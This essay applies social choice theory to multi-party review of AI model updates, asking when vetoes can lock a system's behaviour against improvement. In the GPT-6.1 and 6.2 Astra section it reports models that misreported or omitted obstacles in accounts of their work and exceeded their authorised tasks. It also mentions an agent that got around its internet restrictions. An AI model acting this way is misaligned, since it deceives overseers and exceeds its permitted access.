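# Whether review by several parties can lock in a learned system's behaviour against improvement

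## The review of model updates as a collective choice

A learned system is a computer program, such as the language model behind a chat assistant, whose conduct comes mostly from training and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. Training gradually adjusts the program's parameters, a very large collection of numbers, to bring its outputs closer to what its developers want. The system's behaviour is what it does across different situations, including which questions it answers or refuses, how confidently it words its answers, and what it does with a file or a web browser when it works unattended.

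Developers keep changing a system after release. They train it on new data, reward it for different answers, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, or add a filter. Each such change is an update. Two updates that produce the same behaviour count as one here, because only the resulting behaviour matters to the question of who approves what.

A learned system uses the same parameters for nearly everything it does, so an update meant to fix one fault often changes its behaviour elsewhere. An assistant trained to stop giving dangerous advice about medicines may also start refusing nurses who ask about ordinary doses. People who depend on the system in different ways will then disagree about whether the update is an improvement, which is one reason to consult several of them before making it. Another is that the developer has money at stake. Stelling, Murray and colleagues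 (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point to other high-risk industries, where a structural separation between the people who assess a risk and the people who make the decisions helps keep commercial pressure from overriding safety.

Each additional party whose consent an update needs is another way for the update to fail, and when it fails the system keeps its current behaviour. Review by several parties could therefore leave a system with a behaviour that no available update can displace, even though a better one exists. Whether and when that happens is a question for social choice theory, the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply this theory to how AI systems in general are made. They follow a model from the decision to build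 it, through data collection, labelling and the choice of architecture, to the training objective, and at every stage they find a decision about which people outside the developer hold preferences. They observe that a small number of decision-makers now settle many of these matters centrally, and they look at how to bring more people in. Lock-in becomes possible later, once some of those people have the power to refuse an update.

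### Parties, candidates and winning coalitions

The simplest interesting version of the problem has four voting parties. The overseer, O, is responsible for the system and is usually its developer. The other three, A, B and C, are reviewers. The system's current behaviour is the incumbent, q, and each different behaviour that an available update would produce is a candidate. A behaviour that nobody yet knows how to produce is not a candidate, even if it would please everybody.

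Each party compares every candidate with q and either prefers one or the other or is indifferent. An approval rule lists the sets of parties whose consent is enough to adopt a candidate. These sets are called winning coalitions. With four parties, there are sixteen possible sets, counting the empty one. The only restriction on the rule is that adding a party to a winning coalition must leave it winning, since an extra approval should not block an update.

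Under the rule "O and at least two reviewers", the winning coalitions are {O, A, B}, {O, A, C}, {O, B, C} and {O, A, B, C}. O belongs to all four, so no update can pass without it, which gives O a veto. No single reviewer has a veto, because the other two can supply the required reviewer votes, but any two reviewers can block an update by both refusing it.

For a candidate c, let P(c) be the set of parties that strictly prefer c to q. The condition for a change is then:

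*c replaces q exactly when P(c) is a winning coalition.*

An indifferent party does not count as consenting. If c passes, it becomes the incumbent that the next candidate has to beat; otherwise q stays. Since q never has to win a vote itself, it can remain in force for years even if no winning coalition would have chosen it over the alternatives.

### A worked example

The scores below show how well each behaviour suits each party, and higher is better. The last two columns apply the rule "O and at least two reviewers".

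| Behaviour | O | A | B | C | Prefer it to q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q (incumbent) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | | stays |
| x | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | A, B, C | fails without O |
| y | 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 | O, C | fails, one reviewer short |
| z | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | O, A | fails, one reviewer short |
| w (not yet found) | 5.5 | 7 | 6 | 4.5 | O, A, B | would pass |

Suppose O is the developer of an assistant, A its security team, B an outside evaluator and C a large customer. Candidate x could be a version of the assistant that checks every answer twice. The three reviewers much prefer x to q, but the developer pays for the extra computing and would rather keep q. P(x) is therefore {A, B, C}, and x fails because this set does not include O.

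Candidate y could be an assistant that refuses far less often. That suits the customer very well and the developer fairly well, while the security team and the evaluator both think it worse than q, so P(y) is {O, C}. The proposal has the overseer's support this time but is one reviewer short. Candidate z could be a tighter security regime that interferes with the evaluator's tests and the customer's work. Only O and A support it, so it is also one reviewer short.

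So q stays, even though every party prefers at least one candidate to it: O would accept y or z, A would accept x or z, B would accept x, and C would accept x or y. No single party blocks all three candidates. O blocks x, A and B block y, and B and C block z. Each refusal would look reasonable to the party that made it.

The compromise w would pass, because O gains half a point, A and B gain more, and C, who loses half a point, cannot block it alone. But nobody can propose w until somebody finds an update that produces it. Until then, q is locked in because it belongs to what voting theorists call the core, the set of behaviours that no winning coalition would replace with any available candidate.

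The vote uses only the order of the scores within each column. If all three reviewers raised their score for x from 8 to 80, O would still refuse and x would still fail. The size of the scores matters for other questions, such as whether the survival of q is a loss, which depends on the standard used to judge whether a candidate is better. An 8 for the customer need not represent the same amount of benefit as an 8 for the evaluator.

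### Who can block an update at an AI developer

Applying the model to a real developer requires listing its winning coalitions, and most developers' public documents do not give enough information to do so. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. A safety framework is a company's policy for finding and containing catastrophic risks, including who decides whether a model goes ahead. Most of the twelve did reasonably well on describing a protocol for such decisions. But Stelling and colleagues found it unclear across the frameworks who has final decision or veto rights, and nine companies scored 10% or less for oversight by a board risk committee.

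In OpenAI's framework, which is among the more explicit, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on an AI model and recommends next steps, but the leadership can decide without it and is "responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". The board of directors may reverse a decision or order a different course. In the terms of the model, the leadership is the overseer, the advisory group has no vote, and the board has something close to a veto. This veto is unusual because the board acts after the decision and only where it sees the need, so a decision stands if the board does nothing.

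At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Because that body decides alone, it is the overseer, and no second party has to consent. Naver's framework still earned 90% on the criterion, the same as OpenAI's.

Anthropic's framework, in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, left "the ultimate determination" to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If both must agree, this is a rule of joint consent with two members, but the wording does not settle what happens when they disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive reports on individual models, which does not give them a vote on those models. The board approves the policy itself, and the company consults the Trust on changes to it. Anthropic has since replaced this policy with a third version, which dropped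 the company's commitment to pause unilaterally.

Nvidia may come closest to having a reviewer with the power to stop work. Its framework mentions risk management teams with the authority to intervene, although it does not define their roles. All of this concerns published commitments, and practice may differ. A company may ignore an impressive framework, or have a vague one but a safety team whose objections have always prevailed. The frameworks also deal mainly with large decisions about training and releasing models, and the many smaller updates in between may get much less review, or a different kind.

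Outside reviewers gained considerably more access in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training processes behind them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would adopt the idea too.

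Anthropic put the proposal into practice in October with six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Under the terms set out in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. This is a real change from the 2025 frameworks, none of which promised to leave outside evaluators' findings alone. But it does not apply to every evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with less access, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and the companies choose who evaluates them. The reported terms give no evaluator a vote on whether a model or an update goes ahead. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) called the September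 pledge serious but made the same point about it, that letting others verify what Anthropic does is different from braking.

Outside auditors are in much the same position. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that an Illinois law of July 2026 will require developers of the most advanced models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. Checking compliance with a policy does not give an auditor a say over the next update. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, that signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants auditing and embedded evaluators written into law.

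Amodei earlier called for a government agency that could block an AI model or pull it from the market if it posed an unacceptable risk, much as the American aviation authority does with aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such an agency, so far only a proposal, would have a veto in the full sense of the collective-choice model, at least over the releases it reviewed.

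### How far the voting model fits

Most real review of AI systems, then, is advisory, and a model in which reviewers vote is an idealisation. The model can still represent advisory review. If the overseer O only has to listen, then O alone is a winning coalition, and so is every set that contains O. With the scores in the table, O could then replace q with y over the objections of A and B. The lock-in in the example therefore depends on reviewers whose refusal is binding.

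Evaluators may be able to block an update without any formal right to do so. An embedded evaluator who publishes a damning report can drive away a developer's customers or bring in a regulator, and a developer who expects this may decide never to proceed against the evaluator's advice. The developer's approval rule in practice would then differ from the one in its policy. Only the record of its decisions, especially the cases where a reviewer said no, could show which rule it follows, and that record is mostly private.

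The model also simplifies by assuming that the parties know what a candidate would do, that they vote by their own scores, and that they compare one finished candidate at a time with the incumbent. Real reviewers talk to each other, and they often answer "yes, if you fix the refusals first". In the model, a conditional yes is a no to the current candidate and a request for another one, which somebody still has to find.

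## What it means for a behaviour to be locked in

None of the three candidates in the example had enough of the right supporters to replace q. Voting theorists describe this situation with the winset, the set of candidates that some winning coalition prefers to the incumbent:

*W(q) = every available candidate c for which P(c) is a winning coalition.*

An incumbent is locked in when its winset is empty. Under the rule "O and at least two reviewers", W(q) is empty when only x, y and z are available. Once somebody finds an update that produces w, the winset becomes {w} and q is no longer locked in.

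The core then consists of every behaviour whose winset is empty, meaning that no other behaviour would beat it if it were the incumbent. In the example, all four behaviours are in the core. If the system behaved like x, O would want to go back to q, but the three reviewers would refuse. O and C would like to move from x to y, but they would need one more reviewer. Nothing can beat y, because it is O's favourite and O has a veto. From z, O would move only to y, and only C would agree. So the system would keep whichever of the four it started with. When w becomes available, it enters the core and q drops out, while x, y and z stay.

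Economists first used the core for dividing up goods, where any group of people can leave with what they own. The parties to a review can't do that, because the system has one behaviour for everybody. Only a winning coalition can replace that behaviour.

The same scores give different winsets under different rules. If O alone decides, W(q) is {y, z}. If any three of the four parties can approve a change, it is {x}. If all four must agree, it is empty, and it stays empty even after w becomes available, because w would leave C half a point worse off. Lock-in therefore depends on the available candidates, the parties' preferences and the approval rule, and a change in any of them can end it. With some rules and preferences the core is empty, and theorists have worked out when this can happen.

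### Better by which standard

Lock-in is desirable if q is already the best behaviour available, because an empty winset then keeps q in place. The worry is that an incumbent may be locked in against improvement, meaning that it stays even though an available candidate is better. Identifying such cases requires a standard of what counts as better, and the common standards disagree even about the small example.

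| Candidate | Parties worse off than under q | Votes for and against | Sum of scores (q has 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | O | 3 to 1 | 28 |
| y | A, B | 2 to 2 | 24 |
| z | B, C | 2 to 2 | 20 |
| w (not yet found) | C | 3 to 1 | 23 |

The most cautious standard is the Pareto improvement, a candidate that at least one party prefers to q and no party thinks worse. None of x, y and z qualifies, so by this standard locking in q blocks no improvement. The standard's advantage is that nobody has to weigh one party's gain against another's loss. But one party's tiny loss is enough to disqualify a candidate, and even w, which would pass the vote, is not a Pareto improvement.

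A majority standard calls a candidate better than q if more parties prefer it to q than prefer q to it. By this standard, q is locked in against improvement, because x beats it three to one. The standard needs only each party's order of preference, but it ignores how much anyone gains or loses, and its result depends on which parties are counted. If two more customers with C's tastes joined the review, y would go from a two-two tie with q to a four-two win, even though the assistant had not changed.

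Adding up the scores accounts for the size of gains and losses. By this standard both x and y beat q, and x is well ahead of the other available behaviours, with 28 points against q's 20. O still prefers q. In the sum, the reviewers' combined gain of nine points outweighs O's loss of one, which assumes that a point means the same amount of benefit to every party and that every party deserves equal weight. Suppose O had used a scale ten times as long, giving q 50 and x 40. O's preferences and votes would be the same, but q would total 65 and x only 64.

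If the scores were sums of money, the reviewers could pay the developer's extra computing bill and all four parties would be better off. "x with a payment to O" would then be a new candidate and a Pareto improvement. If nobody can make such a payment, O bears the loss.

A standard can also be independent of the parties' preferences. One might count how often the assistant gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, which matters most to patients, who have no vote. By this standard, q could be locked in against improvement even if all four parties were happy with it. But somebody has to choose the measure, any measure leaves things out, and a party that rejects the measure has no reason to accept the result. Still, when most of the risk falls on people outside the review, it's hard to see how the parties' preferences could settle whether a candidate is better. A claim that review has locked in a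 worse behaviour is incomplete without the standard used to judge it.

### What unanimity can and cannot block

Requiring everybody's consent looks like the surest way to get stuck. There is one kind of candidate, however, that it cannot keep out.

Suppose every party must consent, and somebody proposes a candidate c that every party strictly prefers to q. If every party knows what c would do and votes its preference, they all vote for c. The set of all parties is a winning coalition, so c replaces q.

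The argument also covers every less demanding rule. Adding a party to a winning coalition leaves it winning, so if any set of parties can approve an update, the full set can.

If q survives even though everybody would be better off with c, one of the suppositions must be false. A party may have misjudged the candidate, as a security team would if it mistook a rise in reported faults for a rise in actual faults. A party may have understood the candidate and voted no anyway, hoping to trade its consent for something it wants more, or nobody may have put the candidate to a vote. Honest, well-informed reviewers will not block such a candidate, even if each of them has a veto. This is less reassuring if few updates benefit everybody, as may be the case in a system where one fix disturbs many other behaviours.

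The argument also fails if one party is indifferent. Suppose v is a version of x that runs on cheaper hardware, so that the developer's costs are the same as under q. It scores 5 for O and 8 for each reviewer. P(v) is {A, B, C}, which leaves out O, so v fails under unanimity and under "O and at least two reviewers". No party thinks v is worse than q, and three think it is much better. If v is available, q is locked in against a Pareto improvement, even though nobody has made a mistake or voted strategically.

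Game theorists have a second, smaller version of the core for such cases. It excludes any behaviour that a winning coalition could replace with one that makes some of its members better off and none worse off, so q would no longer belong to it.

The gap is easy to close in theory but harder in practice. A saving of a penny per thousand answers would make O support v. Alternatively, the rule could treat silence as consent, much as OpenAI's board lets a decision stand by doing nothing. But a party that gains nothing from an update still has to spend time reviewing it, which gives it a small reason to prefer q. Silence may also mean that a reviewer never looked, so counting it as consent will let through some updates that nobody checked.

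### Situations that resemble lock-in

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote. The incumbent q is locked in but is not a Condorcet winner, since x beats it by three to one. A Condorcet winner is also not always locked in, because if O alone could approve updates, O could replace it with a behaviour that suited O better.

Training can also get stuck at a local optimum, a setting of a model's parameters where no small adjustment would improve its score on the training objective. This doesn't involve voting, and the developer may escape by taking larger steps or training again from the start. A system can be locked in even when further training could improve it a lot. The developer in the example could produce x tomorrow, and x would still fail because O doesn't want it. A local optimum contributes to lock-in only by limiting which candidates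 the developer can produce.

Failed proposals are also weak evidence that q is locked in, because a developer that tried x, y and z may have stopped looking too soon. If a known technique would produce w, then w is available and in the winset, but nobody has tried it. If no known technique would produce w, q is locked in until research finds one. The two cases look the same from outside, and telling them apart takes a deliberate search for candidates.

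Finally, the parties may be waiting, either because they want more tests or because the developer has paused work for some other reason. Waiting keeps the incumbent in force but does not settle which candidates the parties would accept.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld an update to its most advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had started to release that month. The case is a good test of these distinctions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the company's most aligned, meaning the one that best follows what its users intend. OpenAI had tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

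The candidate was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In internal tests it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports that the model improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means putting in less effort when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work.

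This does not show that GPT-6 Astra was locked in. OpenAI, as overseer, turned down its own candidate, and no reviewer had to block anything. The refusal shows that one candidate was outside the winset. To show lock-in, we would have to show the same for every other update OpenAI could have made at the time, including small changes to instructions and filters. It also isn't clear that GPT-6.1 Astra was an improvement. A user who wants long jobs finished might think so, while a user who relies on the model's account of its own work probably would not.

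OpenAI kept looking for candidates. It planned to keep the withheld model as a base for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. On 17 November, seven weeks after the shelving became public, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). For part of that time OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, after an agent in a separate training run got around its internet restrictions. The pause was a temporary hold in the sense above, because it slowed the supply of candidates but did not determine which ones OpenAI would accept.

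thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. According to the card, the new model was roughly level with the incumbent, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A similar fault was one of the reasons OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Evidently OpenAI does not require a new model to match the incumbent on every measure, and it accepted some loss of openness in return for a more capable model.

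### Stuck today and stuck for good

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for something that lasts far longer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence would make it technologically feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They use the term "artificial general intelligence" for AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They say little about how likely such institutions are.

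In their usage, a feature of the future becomes locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord instead defines lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future have become almost impossible to change. They object that Ord's definition requires first saying who could make the change and what options they would have, which is often difficult. An empty winset is closer to Ord's idea, but the objection has less force here because the approval rule lists the parties who can act, and the available updates are their options.

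Finnveden and colleagues also point out that an institution can be stable against some things and not others. A locked-in incumbent is stable against votes by the present parties, with their present preferences, on the present candidates, but many other changes could dislodge it. If computing became cheaper and O's score for x rose from 4 to 5.5, x would pass with all four votes. A new head of the security team might support y, which needs only one more vote.

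For lock-in to become permanent, these sources of change would have to disappear. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how that might happen. An institution could store AI systems that hold its original values, start a fresh copy whenever a difficult decision arose, and take a majority vote among many copies to cancel out random drift. These reviewers would never retire or change their minds. If every update needed their approval, the incumbent would stay until somebody found a candidate they preferred by their original values. An institution could also become more stable gradually, so there might be no clear moment when lock-in became permanent. Today's review bodies are much less stable than this, because their human members leave and change their minds.

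### When the incumbent ought to stay

Some behaviours are worth locking in. Finnveden and colleagues give basic human rights as an example of something people might want to secure for a very long time, and add that some stability may be needed to keep bad values from being locked in later. The same argument applies on a smaller scale to the review of updates, where the security team and the outside evaluator block candidate y although it has a higher total than q. If they are right that an assistant that refuses less is dangerous, they are doing what the developer appointed them to do.

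They also have reason to worry about whether a mistake could be undone. Suppose y was adopted during a lapse in the review. Going back to q would need O's consent, and O prefers y by 7 to 5, so the bad update would be locked in. Reviewers who foresee this may sensibly refuse y even if they are only moderately sure it is dangerous.

But the same rule keeps out both x and y, whatever their merits. A good behaviour can also become a bad one without changing. An assistant that gives the right doses under this year's medical guidelines will give some wrong ones after the guidelines change, and if its behaviour is locked in, it can't be corrected.

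Finnveden and colleagues find it plausible that an institution should be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The parties reviewing an assistant might agree that no update may weaken its refusal to help poison someone, and let a simple majority decide everything else, including the doses it recommends. This would protect the one behaviour they are sure about and leave the rest open to correction. But an update to the doses could weaken the refusals by accident, so the reviewers would have to retest the refusals with each such update.

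## Vetoes, thresholds and the behaviours no update can displace

The rule "any three of the four parties" has one more winning coalition than the rule "O and at least two reviewers". Under both rules, O can adopt an update together with two or three reviewers, but under the first, A, B and C can also adopt one without O. In the worked example, A, B and C want x, so whether x can replace q depends only on whether the overseer has a veto.

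The table below follows the example past the first vote, on the assumption that somebody has found w. The last column gives the core.

| Approval rule | Can replace q | Would stay once reached |
|---|---|---|
| O alone | y, z, w | y |
| Any three of the four | x, w | x, y |
| O and at least two reviewers | w | x, y, z, w |
| All four | nothing | q, x, y, z, w |

Under the rule "O and at least two reviewers", w replaces q and is then locked in. O prefers both y and z to w, but only C would support a move to y, and no reviewer would support a move to z. All three reviewers prefer x to w, and x has the highest total score, but O still refuses it.

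If any three parties can approve a change, x passes and stays, because no more than two parties prefer any given alternative to x. The result is the same if the developer proposes w first, since A, B and C would then vote to move from w to x. The starting point can still matter under this rule. If the system had started with y, A and B would have wanted to move to x but would have lacked a third vote.

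If every party must agree, no update can replace any of the five behaviours with another, because for each possible switch at least one party has no reason to support it.

### Required consents and extra voters

Suppose a developer keeps its approval rule but also requires one more party to consent to every update. Any update that passes under the new rule would also have passed under the old one, so the winset of any incumbent shrinks or stays the same, and the core grows or stays the same. Raising the number of approvals required has the same effect for the same reason.

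Adding a reviewer has a different effect if nobody needs that reviewer's consent. Suppose a fourth reviewer, D, joins the example while the rule remains "O and at least two reviewers". O and C, who were one vote short for y, can now pass it if D votes for it. The winset of q cannot shrink and may grow, because every old winning coalition still wins and some new ones do too. Adding reviewers may therefore increase or reduce lock-in, depending on whether the developer needs the new reviewer's approval or can merely use it.

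### When some behaviour must be unbeatable

Without a veto, a review may never settle on a behaviour. Suppose any three of the four parties can approve an update, and the parties rank four new behaviours, a, b, c and d, as follows.

| Party | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| O | a, b, c, d |
| A | b, c, d, a |
| B | c, d, a, b |
| C | d, a, b, c |

A system that starts with d moves to c with the votes of O, A and B, then to b with the votes of O, A and C, and then to a with the votes of O, B and C. A, B and C then vote to replace a with d. Three of the four parties thought each update was an improvement. The core is empty, so no behaviour is locked in, but the developer has paid for four updates that returned the system to where it began.

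The Japanese game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura worked out when this can happen in a theorem published in 1979. The theorem uses what is now called the Nakamura number of an approval rule, which is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. For "any three of the four", the number is four. Each of the four three-party coalitions leaves out a different party, so no party belongs to all of them, but any three of those coalitions share one party.

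The theorem has two conditions. The list of possible behaviours, including the incumbent, must be finite, and each party's preferences must be acyclic, meaning that no party prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, or goes round any longer circle of that kind. Then:

*Some behaviour is unbeatable, whatever the parties prefer, exactly when the number of behaviours is smaller than the Nakamura number.*

A party with a veto belongs to every winning coalition, so all winning coalitions have a member in common. The Nakamura number is then treated as infinite, and some behaviour is always unbeatable.

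Ishikawa and Nakamura (1979), in *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game*, give a short proof that also covers more general games. Suppose that every behaviour could be beaten. From any starting behaviour, we could then move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Since the list is finite, the path must eventually return to an earlier behaviour, forming a cycle. A winning coalition supports each step in the cycle. A party that belonged to all of these coalitions would prefer each behaviour to the one before it, all the way round, which is impossible if its preferences are acyclic. The coalitions therefore have no common member, so there are at least as many of them as the Nakamura number, and the cycle contains at least that many behaviours. If the list has fewer behaviours than the Nakamura number, there can be no cycle, and at least one behaviour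 on it is unbeatable.

The other direction requires preferences under which every behaviour can be beaten. To construct them, we arrange the behaviours in a ring and assign each coalition in a smallest collection of winning coalitions with no common member to a different step. Any spare steps go to the full set of parties. Every party is missing from the coalition for at least one step. We cut the ring at that step and have the party rank each behaviour above the one before it. Each coalition then supports its step, so every behaviour loses to the next one in the ring. The rankings of a, b, c and d above come from this construction. For instance, C is missing from the coalition for the step from d to c, so it ranks d first and c last.

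When any k of n parties can approve an update (with k less than n), each smallest winning coalition leaves out n − k of them. The Nakamura number is the fewest such coalitions needed to leave out every party at least once, which is n/(n − k) rounded up. It is 4 for three of four parties and 3 for three of five, so a simple majority of five can approve updates that cycle through three behaviours. It is also 3 for sixty of a hundred, since 100/40 rounds up to 3. Once there are as many behaviours as parties, no threshold short of unanimity guarantees a behaviour that no approved update can displace. A learned system has finitely many possible behaviours, as the theorem requires, because a computer stores each parameter to a limited number of digits, but they far outnumber any group of reviewers.

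Ishikawa and Nakamura also derive a result by Polishchuk for reviews in which some candidates need more approvals than others. Each behaviour can be adopted without the consent of up to a fixed number of parties. An unbeatable behaviour is certain to exist exactly when the sum of these numbers over all behaviours is smaller than the number of parties. In the ring of a, b, c and d, each behaviour can be adopted without one party's consent, so the sum is four. There are also four parties, so an unbeatable behaviour is not guaranteed. If d alone needed everybody's consent, perhaps because it weakened a safeguard, the sum would be three. O would then block the move from a to d, and a would be unbeatable.

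Passing the theorem's limit on the number of behaviours makes an empty core possible but not certain, and how often it happens depends on what the parties prefer. With w included, the main example has five behaviours, too many for the theorem to guarantee a non-empty core under "any three of the four", but both x and y are still unbeatable under that rule.

The existence of an unbeatable behaviour somewhere on the list, which is all the theorem concerns, does not mean that the incumbent is locked in. If O has a veto over the ring, so that the rule is again "O and at least two reviewers", the system can still move from d to c, from c to b and from b to a, because O likes each of these moves. A system that starts with d is locked in only when it reaches a, three updates later, even though an unbeatable behaviour existed from the start. To find out whether the incumbent is stuck, one has to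 look at its own winset.

A veto guarantees that updating eventually stops, provided that the list of behaviours is finite and that the list and the parties' preferences stay the same. Each approved update must move the system to a behaviour that the party with the veto prefers, so the system can never return to one it has left and eventually has no approved move available. The final behaviour need not be a good one. In the ring, the system ends with O's favourite, a, although the three reviewers all prefer d.

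### Lock-in on a scale

Behaviours often lie on a scale, such as how cautious an assistant is, unlike the separate items in the examples so far. A whole range of behaviours may then be locked in. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel studied such ranges in the United States Congress in his 1998 book *Pivotal Politics*. LegBranch's *The Senate is gridlocked but not for the reason you might think* quotes his definition of gridlock as the absence of policy change "in spite of the existence of a legislative majority that favors change". According to the summary in Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen (2012), Krehbiel looks for the pivotal voters, such as the senator whose vote is needed to end a filibuster (a minority's use of delay to stop a bill) or the member whose vote is needed to override the president. The policies that these voters can keep in place form the gridlock interval.

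Suppose the scale, from 0 to 10, is the number of doubtful requests out of ten that an assistant refuses. The developer, O, wants it to refuse 2, the customer wants 4, the outside evaluator 6 and the security team 9. Each party prefers whichever behaviour is closer to its ideal, and for now every point on the scale is available.

Under "O and at least two reviewers", any move needs O's approval, and O wants more caution only if the assistant refuses fewer than 2 requests. A move towards less caution also needs two reviewers. The customer wants less caution only if the assistant refuses more than 4 requests, and the evaluator only if it refuses more than 6, so the move has enough support only above 6. Every incumbent from 2 to 6 is therefore locked in. The same reasoning gives the intervals for other rules.

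| Approval rule | Incumbents locked in |
|---|---|
| Two of the three reviewers, with no vote for O | only 6 |
| Any three of the four | 4 to 6 |
| O and at least two reviewers | 2 to 6 |
| All four | 2 to 9 |

O's veto adds the range from 2 up to 4, where all three reviewers want more caution and O alone prevents it. This is gridlock in Krehbiel's sense. Between 4 and 6, no three of the parties agree on the direction of a change.

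Krehbiel's theory implies, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, that a moderate policy is hard to move and that when policy does swing, it often swings dramatically. The same pattern appears here. If the assistant refuses all ten requests, O, the customer and the evaluator would accept any number of refusals between 2 and 10. If it refuses seven, the evaluator will accept nothing below 5, and the winset runs only from 5 to 7. An incumbent just outside the interval in which no change can pass can therefore move only a little more than one inside it.

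Training rarely lets a developer choose any point. If the only update anyone can produce would take the assistant from 7 to 4, the evaluator will refuse it, since 7 is closer than 4 to its preferred 6. The intervals in the table are therefore the smallest possible, and gaps between the available candidates lock in more incumbents.

The political scientist David Mayhew counted important laws and found no significant difference between unified government and divided government, when the president's party does not control the legislature. This is puzzling because one would expect divided government to produce fewer important laws. Krehbiel's theory of Congress offers an explanation, which is that a president whose party has a majority in both chambers still needs the pivotal senator. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Pivotal Politics* summarises Krehbiel's view that gridlock is "the order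 of the day" even when one party controls both branches.

LegBranch instead argues that the Senate gets stuck because senators on all sides are unwilling to make the effort needed to win, and that a determined majority would usually get its way. A laboratory may have the same problem if the people who want an update have other work to do.

### Vetoes that make no difference

In the unanimity row, the locked-in range runs from the lowest ideal to the highest. If the customer at 4 and the evaluator at 6 gave up their vetoes, the range would still be 2 to 9. If only the security team gave up its veto, the range would shrink to 2 to 6.

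The political scientist George Tsebelis turned this observation into a general way of comparing governments in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is required to change the status quo. The potential for change falls as the number of veto players increases and as their positions move further apart. When a veto player is a group that decides by majority, the potential for change also falls as the group becomes more cohesive, because a divided group has more possible majorities for an update.

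Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, adds a proof of what he calls the absorption rule. If a veto player's ideal lies between those of other veto players, its own veto changes nothing. Suppose that O at 2 and the security team at 9 both prefer some candidate to the incumbent. Both ideals must then lie on the candidate's side of the midpoint between candidate and incumbent, and so must everything between them, including the ideals of the customer and the evaluator. The customer and the evaluator therefore prefer the candidate too. A similar proof works for behaviours that vary in several respects.

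Tsebelis illustrates the rule with the French president. The president's power to refuse a government ordinance hardly matters when he belongs to the parliamentary majority. But when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to introduce the measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

The number of reviewers is therefore a poor measure of how stuck a system is. Under unanimity, a developer could give vetoes to ten more reviewers with ideals between 2 and 9 without locking in any more behaviours, but one new reviewer with an ideal of 10 would extend the locked-in range to 10. This assumes that all the reviewers judge an update correctly and care only about how close it is to their ideal, which is a demanding assumption for thirteen or fourteen reviewers.

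Absorption also applies only to parties with vetoes. Under the rule "O and at least two reviewers", no single reviewer has a veto, and the customer and the evaluator, whose ideals lie in the middle, both help keep the system movable. If either is absent and the rule stays the same, O needs approval from both the other and the security team, and the locked-in range grows from 2–6 to 2–9.

Tsebelis describes a similar effect in the European Parliament, where in some procedures an amendment needs the votes of more than half of all members, not just of those present. If a quarter of the members are absent, an amendment needs two thirds of those present, and if a third are absent, it needs three quarters. Absences were common enough that the Parliament's leaders concentrated votes on Wednesdays. A party that refuses every proposal on principle has the same effect as an absent one. So does a party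 whose support the others will not accept. In the French Fourth Republic, for example, governments often announced that they would not count Communist votes in their favour. In all these cases the formal approval rule stays the same, but fewer coalitions can form.

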